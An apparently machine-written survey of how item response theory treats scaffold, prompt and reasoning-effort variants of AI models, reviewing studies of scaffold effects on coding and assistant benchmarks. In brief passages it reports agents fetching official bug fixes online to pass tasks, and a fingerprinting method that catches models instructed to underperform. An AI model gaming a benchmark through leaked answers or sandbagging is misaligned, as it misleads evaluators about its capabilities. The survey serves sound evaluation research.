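# Scaffold and prompt variants of one AI model: one test-taker or several in psychometric models of capability

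## What counts as a test-taker when a model is tested inside a scaffold?

Psychometrics is the statistics of testing. It uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Examination boards use it for tests such as the SAT and the GRE, and since 2016 researchers have also applied it to language models to learn more from test results than the percentage of correct answers.

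What counts as a test-taker is less obvious for an AI model than for a pupil in a school exam. The same trained model can take a test with short or long instructions, with or without a web browser, and with a little or a lot of computing time, and its score changes each time. Anyone who fits a psychometric model to those results has to decide whether the runs come from one test-taker, several test-takers, or one test-taker under several conditions. Here, *base model* means the trained weights, whatever software surrounds them (not, as in some other writing on AI, a model before its final stages of training).

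### A benchmark as a table

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its results fit in a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each *item* (a single task or question). Each cell holds 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) filled such a table of about a million cells with the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

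The usual benchmark score is the average of a test-taker's row. It discards which items the test-taker solved, and it gives an item that every model passes the same weight as one that only some pass.

An AI model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, a complication that exams for people mostly lack. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial and recommends running several per task. An analyst then has to reduce these trials to one result. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) counted a task in one coding benchmark as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. Repeated trials under identical settings belong in one row because they provide more evidence about the same cell. If the set-up changes between attempts, the analyst has to decide whether to use separate rows.

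### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that estimate abilities and difficulties together from such a table. The simplest member carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, β (beta) is the item's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and in the model those log-odds equal ability minus difficulty: ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − β.

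Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. The formula uses only the difference between ability θ and difficulty β, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. The fit also uses every test-taker's row to estimate each item's difficulty, so adding a row can shift the difficulties and, through them, the abilities of all the other test-takers.

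The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. Real items don't. The two-parameter model, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) writes out for AI agents, gives each item a *discrimination*, or slope, a:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − β))

Suppose one test-taker's ability is half a logit above an item's difficulty and another's is half a logit below. If the item is steep, with a = 2, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so the item separates them well. If it is flat, with a = 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, and a single answer is weak evidence of which of them gave it. The slope also affects how total scores relate to ability estimates. The Rasch model gives the same estimate to test-takers who attempt the same items and get the same number right. The two-parameter model gives more weight to success on steep items, so equal totals can produce different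 ability estimates.

### Local independence

Both models assume *local independence*, meaning that once the ability and the difficulties are known, one response gives no further information about another. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of how AI models answer cultural questions in different languages, formally states that the probability of a whole row of responses is the product of the probabilities of the single responses. If an AI model has a 60% chance of solving one item and a 50% chance of solving another, it should solve both 30% of the time.

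Two tasks can break the rule if they require the same obscure fact. A model will then solve both or fail both depending on whether it can recall that fact, whatever its general ability. The fit still multiplies the probabilities as if the two answers were independent, which makes the ability estimate look more certain than it is.

The assumption must also hold between test-takers. That is usually reasonable for pupils who don't copy, but much less so for two runs of one AI model. Rivera and colleagues built a "fingerprint" of each model from its earlier answers, then used it to detect whether a different model had been silently put behind the same name or the model had been instructed to underperform across the board. The method caught 94–97% of such runs. If ability and difficulty explained everything but chance, a model's past answers could not identify it this way. Models evidently have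 stable peculiarities, items they get right or wrong for reasons that their overall ability doesn't capture, and two runs of the same weights may well share them.

### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It can't open a file or run a program. An *agent* works through a task in many steps with the help of tools, so it needs software around the model. This software, called the *scaffold*, gives the model prompts, tools and memory and determines when a run stops.

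Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a large software project. The scaffold first assembles the model's input text, called the context, from the bug report, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of earlier steps. The model replies, and the scaffold parses the reply as a tool call, a final answer or something malformed. If the reply is a call to run the project's tests, the scaffold runs them and feeds back the output, perhaps cut to length. If the call crashes, the scaffold may try again, pass on the error message or give up. When the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold summarises or deletes the older parts. It ends the run when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowed steps, and the marking program then tests the code as it stands.

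Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this into symbols. Let sₜ be the full state of the run at step t, including any stored memory. The model's next action is a random draw aₜ ∼ π(· | c(sₜ)), where π is the model and c is the scaffold's function for building the context. The model therefore receives only c(sₜ), and at step t + 1 it retains nothing from step t except what the scaffold puts back into the context. Zhang and colleagues use this description to defend a much stronger claim, that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models, but one can accept the description without accepting that claim.

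The table therefore records a 0 whether a failure comes from the model, the scaffold or both. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sorts failures by cause. It calls some "spurious", such as when a bug in the agent's code cuts off the task instructions before they reach the model. Others are "real", meaning that they have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. But even for real failures, METR lists insufficiently sophisticated scaffolding as a possible cause, alongside the model's limits. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally.

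Successes, too, depend on both the model and the scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides an agent's capability into the base model's competence at producing text and the scaffold's organisation of the work, and adds that studies rarely measure how much of a gain comes from each. The split matters because scaffolds can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps of up to nearly 48 percentage points for one model under two scaffolds.

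Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that current papers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the scaffold, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The evaluation harness is more like the exam conditions than part of the test-taker.

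### Variants, systems and elicitation

A *variant* is one base model run under one prompt, reasoning setting or scaffold. A *system* is a base model together with its scaffold. Both words can describe the same run. Calling it a variant groups it with other runs of the same weights, while calling it a system treats it as a separate unit, as a customer who buys a finished coding agent would.

Published counts of "models" often mix up sets of weights with the settings they run with. Hardy and colleagues, following the leaderboard data they analyse, define a model as a language model paired with a reasoning-effort setting, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two models. Their main dataset of 54 models therefore contains fewer than 54 sets of weights. Some systems don't fit this kind of scheme. Ge and colleagues had to leave out agents that combine several language models or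 whose makers don't disclose which model they use.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompting a model to break a task down, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, using agent scaffolds, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research that found gains comparable to using 5 to 20 times the training compute.

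How hard an evaluator should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the purpose of the test. METR's guidelines aim at the capabilities that people could plausibly reach by improving a model after its training, because a thief, an employee or a large population of users might make such improvements. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan and the United States, defines elicitation more generally, as seeking the level of capability relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the upper limit. It also warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if default settings hide an ability, or overestimate it if they keep adjusting prompts against the same test items and overfit to them. To avoid overfitting, it tells evaluators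 to tune on one set of items and report results on another.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score and its score under better elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, under a simple scaffold with no task-specific prompts. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The gap of about 29 points is relative only to the best scaffold published at the time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes measured capability as a lower bound, limited by the elicitation used.

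### Two models, four scores

An invented example shows why the choice of rows matters. Model X takes a benchmark under three scaffolds and scores 50%, 60% and 70%. Model Y takes it under one scaffold and scores 62%. The last column gives the Rasch ability for each score, assuming for simplicity that every item has a difficulty of zero.

| Run | Score | Ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| X, scaffold A | 50% | 0.00 |
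| X, scaffold B | 60% | 0.41 |
| X, scaffold C | 70% | 0.85 |
| Y | 62% | 0.49 |

Y leads by two points if X is represented by its mean of 60%, but X leads by eight if it is represented by its best score. If each of the four runs is a separate row, Y ranks second, between the best version of X and the other two. The ranking still depends on this choice after converting to logits, because the average of X's three abilities is 0.42, below Y's 0.49, while its best is above Y's.

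All the scores are correct, and the rankings differ because the rows stand for different things. Hardy and colleagues call the choice of what a row stands for the choice of the *object of measurement*. If a scaffold suits X, that is useful information for someone choosing a system to deploy, but it is error for someone ranking the models independently of their scaffolds.

An analyst can enter X's results in four ways. The first is to give each variant its own row and its own ability, as standard IRT does when it assigns every agent a separate ID. The second is to merge the three runs into one row, either by averaging them or by keeping only the strongest, as METR tells evaluators to do when they have several versions of an agent. The third is to give X a single ability and estimate a separate effect for the scaffold, as Ge and colleagues do when they add a scaffold's contribution to the base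 model's. The fourth is to keep X as one test-taker but treat the same task under scaffolds A and B as two items, each with its own difficulty.

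## How much does the agent scaffold change a model's score?

The choice among these four treatments matters only if scaffolds change scores substantially. Researchers who varied the scaffold while keeping the base model and tasks fixed have measured differences from zero to nearly 48 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from chance and flaws in the tests, but the rest appears to be real, because some scaffolds work poorly with some models.

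### Differences between identical runs

Measuring a scaffold's effect requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing changes. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran unchanged set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most scaffold comparisons had used one run of each combination, which is too few to separate a scaffold effect from this variation.

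Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use daily (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs with nothing changed. They counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

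A higher flip rate makes the score noisier. Suppose two identical runs disagree on a share f of n independent tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. Each task then adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the two totals, with variance f, so the difference between the two pass rates has a standard deviation of √(f/n). With f = 0.13 and n = 45, this is 5.4 percentage points, and roughly one pair of identical runs in three will differ by more than that. With 445 tasks and the same flip rate, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

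They also give an example of how a single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like a scaffold effect on its own. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

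### Comparisons with large effects

Noise of that size can't explain the largest published gaps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and tests more than one scaffold on some of the benchmarks. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, it compares SWE-Agent, which specialises in editing code repositories, with a general-purpose agent. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the leaderboard for the 48-point gap, name the model as o4-mini. They also quote falls from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46% to 12% for GPT-5 when the general-purpose agent replaced SWE-Agent. These figures show how much a model can lose under a scaffold that doesn't suit the work, but they are weaker evidence about the choice between two good coding scaffolds.

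*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions, which covered two levels of difficulty. The study compared three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. In the second, the model plays a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, it writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

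On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% under ReAct and 84% under the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Chance does not plausibly explain this 28-point gap (95% interval 21 to 36). But the gap excludes runs that ended in a fault in Anthropic's API, which occurred only under the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Neither figure is quite right, because counting the runs as failures penalizes the model for a fault it did not cause, while excluding them probably removes harder-than-average runs. The fault tended to occur after the software had deleted earlier web addresses from a long record.

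ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so the study can't separate the effect of the tools on Opus's gain from the effect of planning. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about 1 point. Scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, differed by 26 points between the same two scaffolds, with an interval of 17 to 36.

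The study registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold, excluding faulty runs, was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. One explanation is that Opus had little room to improve on the easier questions, where it already scored 83% under ReAct, whereas a poor scaffold could leave much more of its ability unused on the harder ones.

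The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds can never be negative, so an interval above zero does not by itself show a real effect. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions is 6 points, with an interval of 2 to 13, but the study could not distinguish the difference between any two of its scaffolds from zero.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, has results from many more tasks. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus 2, which gives the model a bare command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold:

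| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. But even if we treat the two runs of GPT-5.4 mini as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 2.6 points, far below the observed difference of 12.4 points. The scaffold also changes the measured gap between models. GPT-5.4 leads nano by 13 points under Terminus 2 and by less than 3 under Codex, so two competent evaluators using different scaffolds could disagree about whether nano is far behind or nearly level.

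Terminus 2 also did badly in a test of skills needed to find security flaws. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a particular branch of its code. Each agent had one attempt at each of 60 tasks and could check how close it had come. Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% under Terminus 2 and 16.7% under Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max passed none under Terminus 2 and 13.3% under Qwen Coder. With Kimi-K2.6, Terminus 2 did worse despite making a median of 242.5 tool calls per task, against 68 for Kimi Code. Shi and colleagues warn that two such comparisons are too few to support a general rule about developers' scaffolds.

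Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three purpose-built scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a given model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a given scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

That ratio depends heavily on what they chose to compare. Their models were close together on a coding leaderboard, while their scaffolds ranged from a bare loop without retries or checks to one with self-checking, error recovery and rollback. Less similar models and more similar scaffolds could have reversed the ratio. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. When models score only a few points apart on 100 tasks, chance alone would produce many such swaps.

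### Comparisons with small effects

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks and ran three models under three scaffolds on the 642 that remained. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in individual successes and failures, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the particular combination of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was run-to-run variation on particular tasks.

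The scaffold's share of the variance looks negligible, as almost any difference between averages does in a breakdown like this. For example, if two models solve 50% and 60% of the same tasks, the variance between them is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the total variance of the successes and failures is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the ten-point lead accounts for about 1% of the total. It is fairer to compare the scaffold's share with the model's. It is about a ninth as large, or about a quarter if one adds the share for particular combinations of the two. Two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also had little room to improve, since they solved at least 95.6% of the tasks under every scaffold and a better one could have added at most 4.4 points.

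Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For a given model, pass rates under different scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gap has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points, so the experiment neither establishes that scaffolds affect the pass rate nor rules out a large effect.

The scaffolds differed much more in cost. Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,000 used by Goose, another open-source scaffold. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop without a solution, while OpenCode more often ran out of time, so two systems with the same score can behave quite differently.

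Liu and Han estimated how large a difference between scaffolds their data could exclude, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that it is small. They made twelve comparisons, each between two scaffolds on a single model, using 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks outside the hardest 45. In eight comparisons, the whole 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That is a tight bound for two such different scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while Claude Code adds tools for files and searches, long instructions and automatic shortening of the record.

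Liu and Han also looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably beats another. For two models on the hardest 45 tasks, they picked out the cases in which two scaffolds got different results in both of two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of 12 cases, about what chance would give. When they compared the two models under the same scaffold, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. The counts are tiny, but they suggest that stable strengths on particular tasks depend more on the model than on the scaffold.

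Liu and Han cite two other studies with similar results. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model and found no significant gain, although token use nearly doubled.

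The following table sets the designs side by side. It leaves out the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose scaffolds vary from benchmark to benchmark.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per task | Largest gap within one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 139 | 3 | 28 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 models, 2 to 4 scaffolds | 60 | 1 | 32 points |
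| CAIS | at least 4 models, 2 scaffolds | 731 | not stated | 25 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 100 | 2 | 13 points |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 models, 3 scaffolds | 45 | 1 to 3 | 14 points |
| Liu and Han, other tasks | 4 models, 3 scaffolds | 445 | 1 to 2 | 9 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 | 1 | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 642 | 1 | 7.5 points |

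The number of tasks alone does not explain the pattern, since CAIS found large gaps on the biggest task set. The studies with large gaps mostly include a scaffold that is bare, general-purpose or poorly suited to the task, while those with small gaps mostly compare mature coding products on ordinary software repairs. mini-SWE-agent fits this division poorly, because it is nearly as bare as Terminus 2 but scores about as well as the full products.

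### Faulty connections and leaked answers

A scaffold can also score badly because researchers connected it poorly to the benchmark. The connecting code, called an adapter, gives each task to the scaffold and collects the answer. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. This 54-point difference is larger than any scaffold effect reported above, and it comes from code that is part of neither the model nor the scaffold. The same study reports a 27.4-point spread among five scaffolds on one model. Some of that spread may reflect how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark.

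Researchers have also found smaller faults of this kind. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the benchmark's software images before two of the three scaffolds they tested would install. With those two scaffolds, agents also used a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the grader's. In 13 of 5,778 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version, the grader crashed, and the trial counted as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke at once when OpenAI withdrew support for one setting in o3 and o4-mini. They warn that scaffolds can fail without an error message, so the evaluator sees only a low score.

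Leaked answers have the opposite effect. Agents with open network access can often find the official fix for a bug online. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could also search the project's version history for the fix, and it blocked both routes. Kapoor and colleagues dropped one customer-service scaffold from their analysis when their logs revealed leaked data. Some scaffolds make such material easier to reach than others, so comparing scaffolds without these precautions may partly measure access to the answers.

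### Tight limits on context, time and hardware

Scaffolds matter more when a resource is scarce. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at three sizes of context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The plain configuration kept the full record of the run in the context window and stopped when the record no longer fit. The managed configuration shortened old tool output as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated a failing command.

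| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain | Solved, managed | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

The managed configuration also helped three other models at the smallest window, with Devstral going from 22 solved tasks to 53. At the largest window, the advantage disappeared for Qwen3.6 because the record almost always fitted. Lewis made one run per task and tested the three windows at different times, so window size may not fully explain the trend across the rows. Part of the gain at the smallest window also came from the managed configuration taking about twice as many steps, since the plain one had often already stopped. Still, the results help explain why bare scaffolds can perform very poorly in one study and adequately in another. Models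 with large windows rarely need the managed configuration for ordinary repairs.

Other limits are hard to make equal across scaffolds. Vats and Golev allowed two of their scaffolds 40 turns per task. Their testing software had no turn limit setting for OpenCode, which ran until it finished or reached a 15-minute limit. OpenCode went past 40 turns in 12% of its runs with one model and 29% with the other. A turn in one scaffold may contain more calls to the model than a turn in another, so the same turn limit can allow different amounts of work.

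Hardware can shift scores even when the scaffold stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model under one scaffold on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only the memory and processing power available to each task. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous set-up than with the strictest, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

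Raising resources to about three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level raised the score by letting the agent use methods it could not run before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages, which under strict limits exhausts the memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A change of hardware can therefore favour one model's approach over another's. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of under 3 points on such benchmarks until they know that the set-ups match.

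### Vendor tuning and selective reporting

A developer can train a model on records of work done in one scaffold, and the model may then do worse in others. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models with this kind of training lost up to 29 points when moved to a different scaffold, while models without it varied far less. Such training could explain why OpenAI's models did better under Codex, though CAIS did not test this.

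Other evidence suggests that models don't generally score higher under their own developer's scaffold. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max did best under Claude Code, a rival company's product, scoring 35% and 30%, about twice their scores under their own developers' scaffolds. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 under the bare Terminus 2, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Liu and Han ran in all three scaffolds, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs under Claude Code, 37 under mini-SWE-agent and 38 under OpenCode. On the larger task set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

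Selection also inflates the published effects. People who argue that scaffolds matter have reason to quote the widest gaps, and companies that sell scaffolds have reason to publish their gains. Zhang and colleagues' list of scaffold effects draws partly on companies' own posts, so it is useful evidence that large effects occur but not a fair sample for estimating the typical effect.

Even when reported honestly, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds overstates how much they really differ, and the overstatement grows with the number of scaffolds. At the 13% flip rate on 45 tasks, equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 4 points with two scaffolds, 6 with three and 9 with five. A spread of 8 or 9 points among several scaffolds on a few dozen tasks is therefore roughly what chance would produce.

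### Average effects and particular pairings

The large and small results conflict less if we separate a scaffold's average effect from its effect on a particular model. Averaged over seven models on the hardest 45 tasks, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of one another, and every interval included zero. Scaffolds made a larger difference for some individual models, but averaging over models largely cancels such effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 other tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23.

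The Qwen deficit probably comes from how OpenCode handles long replies. Both scaffolds limit the length of each reply. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. This affects only models whose replies are long enough to reach the limit. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended with a reply cut short, and 33 of those failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 trials on the affected tasks, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.076).

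On GAIA, the effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* rejects the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The clearest example comes from the two scaffolds with identical tools. On the harder questions, Haiku scored 26 points higher with the planner-actor-rater design, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with the plan-first design. In Dan and colleagues' data, too, the combination of model and scaffold accounts for slightly more variance than the scaffold alone, and most of the visible spread comes from Inkling.

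A scaffold's effect also depends on the tasks. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest 45 tasks shrank to under 2 points on the other 445. No fixed number of points can therefore correct for a scaffold across models and tasks. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B was 8 or 9 points, but adding those points to DeepSeek's OpenCode score on the hardest tasks would adjust it in the wrong direction, because OpenCode was already ahead there.

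## How much do prompt wording and reasoning effort change a model's score?

Even without a scaffold, a model's score depends on how the evaluator words the prompt and, with most recent models, on the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much working the model writes out before it answers. In recent measurements, rewording a question typically lowers a large model's score by a few points at most, while changing the effort setting can move it by tens of points.

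### Early findings on prompt format

Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only prompt formatting, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, report that these changes moved some open models' accuracy on a task by as much as 76 points, even though the prompts included worked examples. How well a format worked for one model was also a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

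According to the literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, over 6.5 million instances in all, and found that the paraphrases changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. They proposed comparing models by their average score over many prompts. The review also cites an extreme case from Cao and colleagues, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points more with its best.

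### Strict marking

Some of this sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, the marking program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than checking a written answer. Other programs search the reply for a fixed pattern, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. A template is a fixed wording into which the evaluator inserts each question. Where possible, they scored replies both by the older methods and with a second language model as judge, which compared each reply with the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge,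 the standard deviation was half a point. For four open models, using the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means that two templates order the models identically).

The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' headline figure of 0.90 also includes three commercial models, which probably raise the correlation because these models are easier to tell apart from the open ones.

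Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Human markers checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A psychometric model uses the individual answers, so it must account for these changes even when the total score barely moves.

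### Has sensitivity fallen?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models and six open ones on altered versions of well-known benchmarks. Some alterations damaged the text with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

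| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered the scores of these models, except for GPT-5, which ran at its lowest effort setting, but damaged words lowered the scores of all of them. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Under the most harmful word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38.

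Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's successes and failures into a part from differences between questions and a part from differences between wordings of the same question. A question that the model answers correctly under a share p of the wordings contributes p(1 − p) to the wording part. This contribution is zero if the wording never matters and 0.25 if the model succeeds under half the wordings. The wording part made up about half the variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

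Romanou and colleagues point out that those shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because they ran each version once and rerunning the same version might also have flipped some answers. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but a ranking can change just because two models with nearly equal scores swap places.

Sensitivity to format and paraphrase has therefore probably fallen, at least for large models when marking is tolerant. Comparisons with the 2023 results are loose because the models, tasks and marking have all changed. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models generally answer paraphrased questions more consistently, though gaps remain. However, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that only a small fraction of the models it tested kept stable scores when benchmark questions were paraphrased.

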